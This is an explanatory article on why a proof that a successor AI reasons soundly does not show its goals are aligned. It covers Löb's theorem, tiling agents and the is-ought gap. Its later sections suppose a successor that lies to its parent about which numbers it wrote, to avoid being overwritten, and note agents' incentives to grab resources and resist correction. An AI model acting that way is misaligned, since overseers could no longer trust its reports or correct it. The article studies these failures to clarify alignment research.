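# Soundness of a successor AI's reasoning versus alignment of its goals

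## What do "sound reasoning" and "aligned goals" mean for a successor AI?

A successor AI is a system that another AI builds or trains, or that an AI becomes by rewriting its own program until it is something new. People who worry about where a chain of successors might lead have long been drawn to the idea of proving mathematically that a successor deserves trust before anyone switches it on. There are two different things to prove. One is that the successor reasons soundly, meaning that whatever it proves is true. The other is that its goals are aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues goals that the people concerned would want pursued.

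Suppose an AI system that runs a large city's electricity grid designs its own replacement and provides a proof that the replacement's reasoning is sound. The engineers run the proof through a checking program, which confirms every step. What have they learned about what the replacement will try to do?

By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But the company adds that no AI system yet designs and develops its successor without people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

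### Theories, proofs and truth

A theory, usually written T, is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a few axioms about counting, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number. Induction supplies infinitely many axioms, one for each property the language can express, but a computer can still check whether any given statement is an axiom.

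A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule of inference. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 follows from two axioms of Peano arithmetic. The first is that x + 0 = x, and the second is that adding the number after y to x gives the number after x + y. Since 1 is the number after 0, 1 + 1 is the number after 1 + 0. And 1 + 0 is 1, so 1 + 1 is the number after 1, which is 2.

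Checking a list like this takes no insight and no trust in whoever wrote it. That is much of its appeal for the grid engineers, who may understand very little of how their AI system arrived at its design. But the check covers only the derivation. If the formal description of the replacement leaves out something important about the machine that will run, checking the proof won't reveal the omission, even if the proof is flawless.

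A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, meaning both a statement and its negation. Peano arithmetic proves that 0 is not 1, so adding "0 = 1" as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the enlarged theory also proves that 2 + 2 = 5.

A theory is sound if every statement it proves is true, which for arithmetic means true of the ordinary whole numbers. A sound theory never proves anything false, but it may leave many truths unproved. The theory whose only axiom is x + 0 = x is sound but nearly useless, and a reasoner that never proved anything would also be sound.

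A theory is sound if its statements are true of its subject matter. Every sound theory is consistent, since a statement and its negation can't both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, a theory whose only axiom is 1 + 1 = 0 is consistent because it correctly describes a dial with two positions, on which two steps bring the pointer back to where it started. The same theory is unsound as a description of the whole numbers, where 1 + 1 = 0 is false.

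Finally, a theory is complete if it can prove or refute every statement in its language. A theory whose only axiom is x + 0 = x can neither prove nor refute 1 + 1 = 2, so it is incomplete simply because it has too few axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives two examples of complete theories, the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication and, more surprisingly, the elementary theory of the real numbers with both operations. A computer can decide every question that either theory's language can express.

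### What the theorems of Gödel and Löb forbid

For whole numbers with both addition and multiplication, however, the logician Kurt Gödel proved two incompleteness theorems at the start of the 1930s. The first, in the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, is that if a theory is consistent, has axioms that a computer can recognise, and contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, then some statement in its language has neither a proof nor a refutation in the theory. Adding that statement as an axiom produces a new theory, which has the same limitation.

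So the first theorem forbids a single theory that answers every arithmetical question. People often take it to show that some truths are beyond all proof, which *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* lists as a common misunderstanding. A statement with no proof in one theory always has a proof in some other theory, if only because the other theory may contain it as an axiom. (Whether anybody should believe that axiom is a separate question.)

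Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof. This turns claims about what T proves into claims about numbers, which T may be able to prove. "T is consistent" becomes "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from T". The second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent T with enough arithmetic cannot prove this statement about itself. A different theory may well prove it. In 1936, for example, Gerhard Gentzen proved Peano arithmetic consistent using a form of induction stronger than any in Peano arithmetic.

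Adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a much more worrying example than the two-position dial. If the enlarged theory proved a contradiction, Peano arithmetic alone could show that the added axiom leads to a contradiction, and so could prove its negation, "Peano arithmetic is consistent". Gödel's second theorem rules that out if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the enlarged theory is consistent too. But the added axiom means that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from Peano arithmetic. No such number exists, so the axiom is false and the enlarged theory is unsound.

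The falsehood never leads to a contradiction. For each number 0, 1, 2 and so on, the enlarged theory correctly proves that the number does not encode such a proof, but it also proves that some number does.

This could matter in practice. A program could search through all the proofs in Peano arithmetic and halt if it found one that ends in 0 = 1. A successor that reasoned in the enlarged theory could prove that this program will eventually halt. The program in fact runs forever, so a plan that waited for it to finish would never be completed. Engineers who looked only for contradictions in the successor's conclusions would never find anything wrong. Anyone who means to act on what the successor proves therefore needs soundness, at least for the kinds of statement they will act on, and not just consistency. Requiring 1-consistency would have ruled out the enlarged theory. This property is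 equivalent to soundness for claims that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists, which include claims that a program halts.

Soundness is harder to state in full than consistency. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula in the language of such a theory can define truth for that language, so "everything T proves is true" can't be stated inside T. The usual substitute is the soundness schema, which contains the statement "if T proves φ, then φ" for each statement φ.

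In 1955 Martin Hugo Löb published a theorem that determines exactly which members of the family T can prove. T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ, so the only instances of its own soundness that T can prove are redundant. For example, Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 1 = 2", but it also proves 1 + 1 = 2 itself. Goodstein's theorem states that certain sequences of whole numbers all eventually reach 0. Mathematicians have proved it by stronger methods and have shown that Peano arithmetic does not prove it. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds". Löb's theorem also implies Gödel's second theorem, because when φ is "0 = 1", the statement "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T is consistent".

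If the grid engineers' old system and its replacement reason in the same theory, the old system cannot have proved the soundness schema for the replacement unless the theory is inconsistent, in which case the proof is worthless. A genuine proof needs an assumption that goes beyond the replacement's own theory, and the engineers should ask what that assumption is and why they should accept it. The Löbian obstacle is the difficulty this creates for an agent that wants to trust a successor with the same theory. It is the starting point of the tiling-agents argument about idealised agents that build copies of themselves.

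None of this fits a language model such as Claude neatly, because it has no list of axioms and most of its output isn't a proof. Soundness in the exact sense applies to an idealised reasoner, or perhaps to a system that acts only on statements a proof checker has accepted.

### Goals, utility functions and alignment

A goal is an outcome that a system chooses its actions to bring about. The simplest formal models represent a goal as a single formula, the goal statement G, which an idealised agent tries to make true. For the grid, G might be a formal version of "no hospital loses power this winter".

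A goal statement is all or nothing, and most real choices involve degrees and chances. A utility function handles these by giving every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. The agent then picks the action with the greatest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here *a* is an action, the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of *o* if the agent takes *a*, and u(o) is the utility of *o*.

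Suppose that in a power shortage either a hospital or a data centre keeps power, but not both. The hospital keeps power with probability 0.9 under plan A and 0.2 under plan B. If the successor's utility function assigns 10 to powering the hospital and 0 to powering the data centre, plan A has an expected utility of 9 and plan B has 2, so the successor chooses A. If the two utilities are swapped, plan A has an expected utility of 1 and plan B has 8, so it chooses B. Both versions of the successor could reason in the same sound theory and agree on every prediction, but the second would probably leave the hospital without power.

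Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a utility function alone doesn't fully describe an agent. A full description must also specify which possible worlds the agent considers, how likely it thinks each one is, and how a model of a world is scored.

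In the same agenda, Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They add in a footnote that the interests of all sentient beings should count, not only those of humans. The definition requires both reliability and beneficial goals. A replacement that dependably deprives the hospital of power is reliable but not aligned, and neither is one that has the right goal but pursues it so erratically that the lights go out.

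The agenda separates three challenges behind the definition: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, specifying beneficial goals, and making the agent tolerate its designers' errors.

Sound reasoning is part of what makes an agent reliable. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to design agents that "reason well and behave as intended" even in situations that no programmer foresaw. They illustrate the danger with a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which a search algorithm was supposed to make an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would not have produced this result.

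The agenda divides the work on reliability into four topics: how an agent should model a world that it is part of, how it should make decisions, how it should handle uncertainty about logical facts it hasn't had time to work out, and how it can reason dependably about agents more intelligent than itself. The grid system faces the last of these, called Vingean reflection, when it assesses a smarter replacement. A soundness proof therefore addresses part of reliability, which is one of the agenda's three challenges. Even an agent that fully met the reliability challenge would only be one that "can at least be aligned with some end goal", and that goal could be terrible.

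Specifying beneficial goals is a separate task, and Soares and Fallenstein argue that it leaves little room for error. More resources make nearly any goal easier to achieve, so most agents would have a reason to take resources that people are using. They would also have a reason to deceive or resist anyone who might stop them. Better reasoning doesn't obviously help, since it also makes an agent better at spotting opportunities to do these things. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that designers will probably need agents that learn what to value, because "beneficial" is hard to specify concretely.

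The remaining challenge assumes that early systems will contain mistakes. Designers then need an agent that helps them correct its design, even though by default it would have an incentive to prevent the correction. Soares and Fallenstein had human programmers in mind, but in the grid case the designer is itself an AI system. The replacement may inherit the designer's errors, and nobody has certified the designer's goals. Soares and Fallenstein warn that no AI problem can be safely delegated to a highly intelligent agent with incentives to manipulate or deceive its programmers. A machine-checkable proof removes some of that worry, because a deceptive author can't make an invalid step valid. But the author still chooses which statement to prove, and a system with bad goals could truthfully prove that a successor with the same bad goals reasons soundly.

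## What does a proof that a successor reasons soundly establish?

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) uses a soundness proof in an argument about idealised agents that build other agents. An agent "tiles" if its way of making decisions leads it to approve successors much like itself, goals included, so that the pattern repeats from one generation to the next. The argument uses the successor's goal and the soundness of its reasoning at different points, so we can examine them separately.

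Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were interested in proof because small risks accumulate. Suppose a system rewrites itself 1,000 times, and each rewrite independently has a 0.1% chance of corrupting its goals. The chance that the goals survive all 1,000 rewrites is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Testing each new version on a sample of problems would leave some independent risk every time. Proofs don't add risk in this way, because if the axioms are true, so is every theorem. The axioms may still be false, but that risk doesn't grow with the number of rewrites.

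### The parent's argument

Imagine a world that consists of two registers, memory slots that each hold a whole number. If the numbers have a sum of 8 and a product of 12, the owner receives 20 dollars. If nobody touches the registers, the owner receives nothing. Any other pair of numbers costs the owner 1,000 dollars. Let G be the goal statement "the registers hold two numbers with a sum of 8 and a product of 12".

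A parent agent could fill in the registers itself, but it is considering building a successor to do the job. Both agents reason in the same theory T and take an action only after proving that the action achieves G. Building a successor is also an action, so the parent must first prove that building this particular successor achieves G.

The parent starts by reading the successor's program. It finds a proof checker for T, wired up so that the successor can't write a pair of numbers until the checker has accepted a proof that writing them achieves G. From this the parent can prove, for every action b:

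If the successor takes action b, then T proves "b achieves G".

This is the successor's action condition, which introduces the goal into the argument. The parent learned the goal by reading the formula in the program, not by inferring it from the quality of the successor's reasoning.

But the parent needs b to achieve G, and so far it knows only that T has a proof that b achieves G. To get from the proof to the fact, it uses the soundness schema for the successor's theory, which contains this line:

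If T proves "b achieves G", then b achieves G.

G appears here only because the parent needs that instance of the schema. The schema also has an instance for every other statement in the language, including "7 is prime" and "b makes G impossible", so someone could prove the whole schema without knowing what the successor is for.

The parent combines the two lines and concludes that any action the successor takes achieves G. If □ means "T proves" and b means "the successor takes action b", the action condition is b → □(b → G) and the relevant instance of the schema is □(b → G) → (b → G). Together they imply b → G.

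There is a gap, since the successor might never act. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore let the parent accept a slightly weaker guarantee, that each of the successor's actions either achieves G or changes nothing important. They separately require that nothing important happens if the successor stays idle. The registers meet that requirement because leaving them alone does no harm.

The successor doesn't need exactly the parent's goal, either. The parent only needs an action condition from which G follows. A successor that aimed at "the first register holds 2 and the second holds 6" would pass, since anything that achieves this also achieves G.

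### The Löbian obstacle

The parent can easily prove the action condition, which is an ordinary fact about how a program works. The difficulty is proving the soundness schema, because by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G" only when T already proves that b achieves G.

Suppose the action is writing 2 and 6. T proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, so it proves that this action achieves G, and the instance of the schema for this action follows immediately. Now suppose the action is writing 3 and 5. T proves that 3 × 5 is 15, not 12. But the parent can't prove that T doesn't also prove that 3 × 5 = 12, because that would prove T consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. So the parent can't prove that the successor will never find a proof that 3 × 5 = 12 and write 3 and 5. Nobody who trusts ordinary arithmetic would worry about this, but the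 parent may act only on what it can prove.

The obstacle is easy to avoid with the registers, because the successor could multiply the two numbers and compare the result with 12, and the parent could prove that the multiplication routine works. The obstacle matters when no direct calculation settles whether an action achieves the goal, so the successor has to rely on proofs. Keeping a city's hospitals powered all winter is presumably such a goal.

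Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives a version of the problem in which the parent hands over no decisions. A machine M may act once it has established a certain statement. It builds an assistant that only proves theorems, in the same formal system that M uses, and alerts M when it has proved that statement. After the alert, M knows that the assistant has a proof but can't conclude that the statement is true. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed. M has the same problem with its own reasoning, since it could prove that the statement has a proof far too long to write down and still be unable to act.

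M's designers could tell it to treat "there is a proof" as permission to act. Weaver points out that this solves the problem with the assistant but not every such problem. M might prove "either the statement is true or it has a proof" without being able to prove either half, and then it would again lack permission to act.

### Why the chain runs out

The parent can assume that the successor's theory is sound. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ together with the soundness schema for T₀. If T₀ is sound, then so is T₁, and a parent that reasons in T₁ can carry out the whole argument for a successor that reasons in T₀.

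But T₁ doesn't contain the soundness schema for T₁, and Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that schema, so a parent that reasons in T₁ can approve a weaker successor but not an equal one. A parent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor in T₄, which can approve one in T₃, and so on, until the fifth successor reasons in T₀.

Starting with a higher-numbered theory only delays the end of the countdown. A parent using a theory that combined T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest could approve a successor that uses T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but it has to pick some number, and the countdown from there is finite. Mathematicians can extend the numbering past infinity with ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals also ends.

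Each successor can prove less than its parent. The parent needs a soundness schema that covers statements with a variable for any number, because the successor could write infinitely many pairs. With the schema in that form, T₁ proves Goodstein's theorem, which T₀ cannot prove. A successor that reasoned in T₀ would never carry out a plan that depended on this theorem, though its parent could have.

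Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He calls an AI truthful if everything it knows is true, which is the same as soundness, and he ranks truthful AIs by the ordinals they can recognise. He uses computer programs as names for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything names 0, a program that prints that program names 1, and a program that prints the names of 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names the first infinite ordinal. In general, a program is a name if it prints only names, and it names the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals whose names it prints.

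Suppose X writes Y without help, knows Y's code, and knows that Y is truthful. X can then write a program that prints every name Y would list. Because X knows Y is truthful, X knows that the program prints only genuine names. X therefore knows that the program is itself a name, and it stands for an ordinal above all those on Y's list, so X ranks above Y. Ranks are ordinals, which cannot decrease forever, so a chain in which each AI writes the next without help, knows its code, and knows it is truthful must be finite.

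Alexander argues that the ranking measures a kind of intelligence, though he allows that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for it. Y could still be much faster than X and better at practical problems. Two parents could also get around the theorem by each writing part of Y's code and keeping it secret from the other. The theorem doesn't involve goals, so it would hold just as well for a line of AIs that were trying to wreck the power grid.

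There are several ways round the obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show how to build an endless series of theories in which each has a conditional soundness schema for the next. The condition holds at every step, but none of the theories can prove that it always will. The theories also prove that the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent, so they are unsound if those axioms are consistent. Weaver adds a notion of "assertible" to arithmetic to get a system that proves all its own theorems are assertible, though it can't in general go from "this is assertible" to "this is true". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider agents that weigh probabilities and maximise expected utility. The obstacle doesn't apply to these agents.

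Loosening the action condition is a more dangerous way out. Suppose the successor may take any "acceptable" action, where an action is acceptable if it achieves G or if T proves that it is acceptable. The second condition is meant to let agents rely on each other's proofs, so that the parent can trust its successor's. But T can now prove from this definition that if T proves an action acceptable, then it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that the action *is* acceptable, and the same reasoning works for every action. The successor could write 3 and 5, or 1 and 1, because G would no longer restrict what it does.

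### Approving a successor without predicting it

The parent's argument was deliberately about "any action b" rather than a particular one. According to the Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, an agent can't predict in detail what a smarter successor will do. *New report*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that an agent that could make such predictions would already be as smart as its successor.

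Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making the same moves. As a chess program gets stronger, you become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. A reader objects in a comment on the page that anyone could work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. That's true, but it would take far too long to be practical, so the principle is best read as a claim about what agents can predict in the time they have.

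Ordinary planning is partly like this. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, you might plan your driving route before you visit a new city, but you wouldn't plan each step you take. Standard decision theory represents this badly because it assumes an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and so could work out exactly what its future self would do.

The principle also rules out an apparently simple way around Löb's theorem. The parent could list actions it has already proved to be good and build a successor that chooses only from that list. The parent could then prove every instance of the schema that it needs. But the successor could never do anything the parent hadn't already thought of, and presumably the reason to build a smarter successor is to have it find such actions.

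A parent that can't foresee its successor's actions must base its confidence about the outcome on something else, which makes the successor's goal more important. Spectators expect Deep Blue to win because they know that it plays well and that its programmers built it to win. If someone had secretly reversed its evaluation of positions, so that it preferred losing ones, it would have used the same skill to find terrible moves.

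### Two successors with the same soundness proof

Suppose the parent receives two designs for the register job. Successor A has the goal "sum 8 and product 12". Successor B is the same program, with the same axioms, rules of inference and proof checker, except that its goal is "sum 8 and product 15".

A looks for a pair of numbers that it can prove will achieve its goal. It proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, writes 2 and 6, and earns its owner 20 dollars. B proves that 3 + 5 = 8 and 3 × 5 = 15, writes 3 and 5, and costs its owner 1,000 dollars.

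B has made no mistake in arithmetic. A could have proved everything that B proved, since both reason in T. If T includes the payment rules, B could have proved beforehand that writing 3 and 5 would lose 1,000 dollars. That theorem would not have changed what B did, because B's action condition doesn't mention money.

A proof that A reasons soundly would normally show that the axioms of T are true and that each rule of inference leads from true statements only to true ones, so every statement with a proof in T is true. The same proof would work for B with only the name changed, and it doesn't mention the numbers 12 or 15.

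The parent can use the soundness proof, which was supposed to be reassuring, to prove that B will lose its owner 1,000 dollars if it acts at all. The parent can see from B's program that B takes an action only if T proves that the action will give sum 8 and product 15. By the soundness schema, any action B takes will have that result, so the product will not be 12 and the owner will lose the money. Without soundness, B might have written 2 and 6 by mistake and avoided the loss.

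Soundness still matters because it connects the goal in a successor's program to the result in the registers, whichever goal the program contains. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that an agent with an inconsistent theory can prove that any action achieves its goal. A successor C with A's goal and such a theory might write 2 and 6, or 3 and 5, or 400 and 1, depending on which "proof" it found first. The parent could read the right goal in C's program and still have no idea what C will do.

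The same division appears in a theorem about programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects, assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only true facts about what the programs do.

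FairBot's fairness comes from its rule for acting, and the assumption about Peano arithmetic guarantees only that the rule has its intended effect. You could write another program that defects whenever it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Under the same assumption, every such defection would exploit a cooperating opponent.

### What else a good outcome requires

Levine observes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. He adds that a drone with a friendly goal is still dangerous if its map labels a highway as the delivery address, because it will set the pizza down in traffic. For a sound successor to produce a good outcome, several other things have to be true:

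1. Its axioms about the world are true, as well as its axioms about mathematics.
2. It really can't act without satisfying the action condition.
3. G is what the people concerned want.
4. The hardware runs the program that the parent examined.
5. Nothing terrible happens if the successor does nothing.

Strictly speaking, a theory is sound only if its axioms about the world are true, because a theory with a false axiom proves at least one false statement. But the usual soundness proof begins by assuming that the axioms are true. Suppose the parent and the successor share a theory that includes the false axiom that a product of 15 pays 20 dollars. If the successor's goal is to earn 20 dollars, it will prove that writing 3 and 5 achieves the goal, and the proof will pass the proof checker. Adding the soundness schema wouldn't help the parent discover the error.

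Mathematics can't supply the missing assurance. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* contrasts theorems of Peano arithmetic, which don't depend on observation, with proofs about a goal in the agent's environment, which depend on assumed prior probabilities. Even an agent that only looks for correlations between its actions and its observations has to assume that its memory is reliable. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) adds that working backward from good consequences to good actions requires a model of the world, and that modeling people requires psychology and sociology, which are much less successful than physics. The grid engineers would need axioms about how millions of customers respond to a cold snap.

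The action condition has to cover everything the successor can do. If an emergency override can open a circuit breaker without consulting the proof checker, then the parent's statement about "any action b" is false. Editing its own program has to count as an action as well. Otherwise successor A could change the 12 in its goal to a 15 without proving anything, and from then on the parent's argument would describe a program that no longer existed. When the condition does cover changes of this kind, each generation has to prove that the next will achieve G, which is how a tiling agent passes on its goals. (Later theorems about goal preservation take up this idea directly.)

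The argument connects the successor's actions only to G, the formula that the parent uses, and doesn't show that G captures what was intended. If G for the grid is "no hospital loses power this winter", the successor could satisfy it by blacking out every home in the city. Levine gives a similar example from mathematics, in which an AI tool produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A parent with a badly chosen G could check every successor carefully and still pass the mistake on unchanged each time. Stating G correctly is a separate and hard problem.

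The hardware matters because the parent reasons about a program that a physical machine has to run. An electrical fault could make successor A write a 7 instead of a 6. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff think that proof is most plausible for changes an AI makes inside a computer chip, where engineers have worked hard to make events predictable. They say the logic they use is "a poor representational fit" to most environments outside the chip.

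The example assumes that doing nothing is safe for the registers. But a grid controller that waited for a proof before it adjusted the power stations could cause a blackout without breaking any of its rules. In a related puzzle, the procrastination paradox, an agent keeps putting off a task because it trusts its later self to do it.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concede that their model is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". They compare it to a description of a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. They say that such a description isn't enough to build Deep Blue, but that someone who can't give even that is confused about chess. One commenter on their announcement argued that there are so many possible models of a self-improving AI that work on any single one will probably be irrelevant.

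That seems a fair objection to expecting much practical help from solutions to the Löbian obstacle, especially since the obstacle disappears for agents that reason with probabilities. The separation between reasoning and goals still holds for these agents. If an agent maximises expected utility, you can make its probabilities as accurate as you like without changing its utilities.

### Why true beliefs don't ensure honest reports

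A proof that a successor reasons soundly doesn't establish that engineers could ask it about its goals and believe the answer. Soundness concerns the statements that the successor proves, and a report is an action, so a successor could reason soundly and still lie about its goals.

Suppose successor B has written 3 and 5, and the parent will overwrite them if it finds out. B can prove that if it sends the message "I have written 2 and 6", the parent will leave the registers alone, and the sum and product will stay at 8 and 15. B's action condition therefore allows it to send the message. Everything B has *proved* is true, including its prediction about how the parent will react. The message is false, but B never proved it and only needed to prove that sending it would achieve its goal.

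B would have a reason to lie because the parent could interfere. Soares and Fallenstein warn about this incentive to deceive. A sound successor with a good model of the engineers could also work out which false statements they would accept.

Weaver's theorem-proving assistant is honest by design, because M programs it to send an alert when it has proved the relevant statement. To rely on an alert, M has to know that the assistant sends one only after finding a proof, and that what the assistant proves is true. Soundness covers only the truth of what the assistant proves, so M would have to verify the rule about alerts by reading the program, just as the parent verified the action condition.

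Engineers could write a similar rule into a successor that allows it to report only statements it has proved. That would rule out the lie about 2 and 6, but B could still truthfully report that the numbers in the registers add up to 8 and leave out the product.

The parent could instead refuse to rely on reports and demand proofs that it can check, as M does with its assistant. It could ask B to prove that the numbers B proposes to write have product 12. If B proposes 3 and 5 and its theory is sound, it cannot produce such a proof, even if deceiving the parent would serve its goals. This works when the parent knows which statement matters and the proof is short enough to check. Knowing what to ask would be much harder if the system were running a city's electricity grid.

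## Could sound reasoning give a system good goals by itself?

Successor B, whose goal was to write numbers with a product of 15, wrote 3 and 5 even though it could prove that doing so would cost its owner $1,000. If B had reasoned further, might it have concluded that it ought not to ruin its owner, and given up its goal?

Sound reasoning could by itself give B good goals only if B reached a true conclusion about what it ought to do and that conclusion then changed what it does. Philosophers have argued about both steps for centuries, mostly with people in mind.

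### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, complained that other writers on morality began with claims about what is the case, concerning God or human affairs, and then moved without warning to claims about what people ought to do. He found it "altogether inconceivable" that anyone could deduce the second kind of claim from the first.

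Suppose the grid controller proves that cutting power to a hospital will kill patients. It doesn't logically follow that the controller ought to keep the power on. The controller would also need a premise such as "one ought not to kill patients", which is already a claim about what ought to be done. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, reads Hume as making the purely logical point that the conclusion of a valid argument can't contain anything that wasn't in the premises. Hume probably had syllogisms in mind, and a valid syllogism's conclusion contains only terms that appear in its premises.

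Modern logic allows many more kinds of argument, and some of them seem to break Hume's rule. The logician Arthur Prior defended the rule in a 1949 book and then attacked it in a 1960 paper, "The Autonomy of Ethics". One of his arguments, slightly simplified, starts from the fact that people in England commonly drink tea. It follows that either they do, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The argument is valid because "P or Q" always follows from P.

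Hume's rule fails whether or not that conclusion is a moral statement. If it is, Prior has derived a moral statement from a fact about tea. If it isn't, we can combine it with another non-moral premise, "people in England do not commonly drink tea", to derive that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral statement.

Prior gave other examples that look less like tricks. In one, the premise is that undertakers are church officers, and the conclusion is that if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be too.

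### What logicians have proved since

Pigden noticed that the same problem arises with claims about hedgehogs. You can also infer from the fact about tea that either people in England commonly drink tea or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs, but nobody would think this told them anything about hedgehogs.

His repair is a theorem about first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". If a descriptive term such as "hedgehog" appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, you can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other term of the same grammatical type, and the argument will still be valid. This works because the premises put no limits on what "hedgehog" means. Suppose replacing it with "astronaut" could make the conclusion false while the premises were true. Then reading "hedgehog" to mean "astronaut" would give the original argument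 true premises and a false conclusion, so it wouldn't have been valid.

The theorem covers "ought" only if "ought" is an ordinary term like "hedgehog". Many logicians treat it as part of logic itself, like "not" or "possibly". *Barriers to Entailment* (Pigden 2025), a review of a book by the philosopher Gillian Russell, explains a result that Gerhard Schurz proved for a wide range of such systems. In Schurz's version, you can replace what ought to happen with anything else and the argument stays valid. The fact about tea therefore gives equal support to a version of Prior's conclusion in which all New Zealanders ought to be pampered. Such an argument can't help anyone decide what to do, because it works equally well for any duty and its opposite.

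Schurz's result applies to systems without built-in principles that link facts to duties. But one such principle, "ought implies can", is very plausible. If nobody can do something, then nobody has a duty to do it, and this seems to be a valid step from a fact to a claim about duty. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, argued that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", a related objection to an earlier proof of Hume's rule.

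Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* gives a theorem that handles these cases. The setup is a list of all the possible worlds, with some marked as ideal. "It ought to be that p" is true if p is true in every ideal world. A statement is normative if changing which worlds are marked can turn it from true to false. The statement about tea isn't normative, because changing the marks doesn't change how much tea people drink.

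Russell proves that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion unless the truth of the premises guarantees that the conclusion stays true however you move the marks. To see why, suppose you could make the conclusion false by moving the marks in some case where the premises are true. The premises would still be true because they are descriptive, so the argument would have true premises and a false conclusion, which makes it invalid.

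Prior's first step falls under the exception, because if people in England commonly drink tea, "tea or shooting" is true whatever the ideal worlds are like. His second step isn't a counterexample because its premises, taken together, are normative. "Ought implies can" also falls under the exception, since something that happens in no possible world can't happen in an ideal one.

Under the theorem, the only statements about duty that facts can entail are those true under every choice of ideals, so facts alone never support one set of ideals over another. If the grid controller proves that it can't supply both the hospital and the data centre, it may conclude that it has no duty to supply both, but it can't deduce which one it ought to supply, because that depends on which worlds are ideal.

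This doesn't show that there are no moral facts. As Pigden points out, Russell proves similar limits on deducing the future from the past and general claims from particular ones, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about the future. People make predictions by induction rather than deduction, and perhaps they learn about right and wrong without deduction too. Definitions might also connect facts to duties. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* notes that a truth about the meaning of "wrong" could do this, just as the meaning of "bachelor" connects being a bachelor to having no wife.

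But a successor that acts only on proofs would need the connecting principle among its axioms. If the principle were true, the successor could soundly prove much about what it ought to do. However, the usual soundness proof would assume that the principle is true, along with the other axioms.

### The orthogonality thesis

Even if a successor did discover the truth about right and wrong, it might not care. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An extremely intelligent machine could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

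Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

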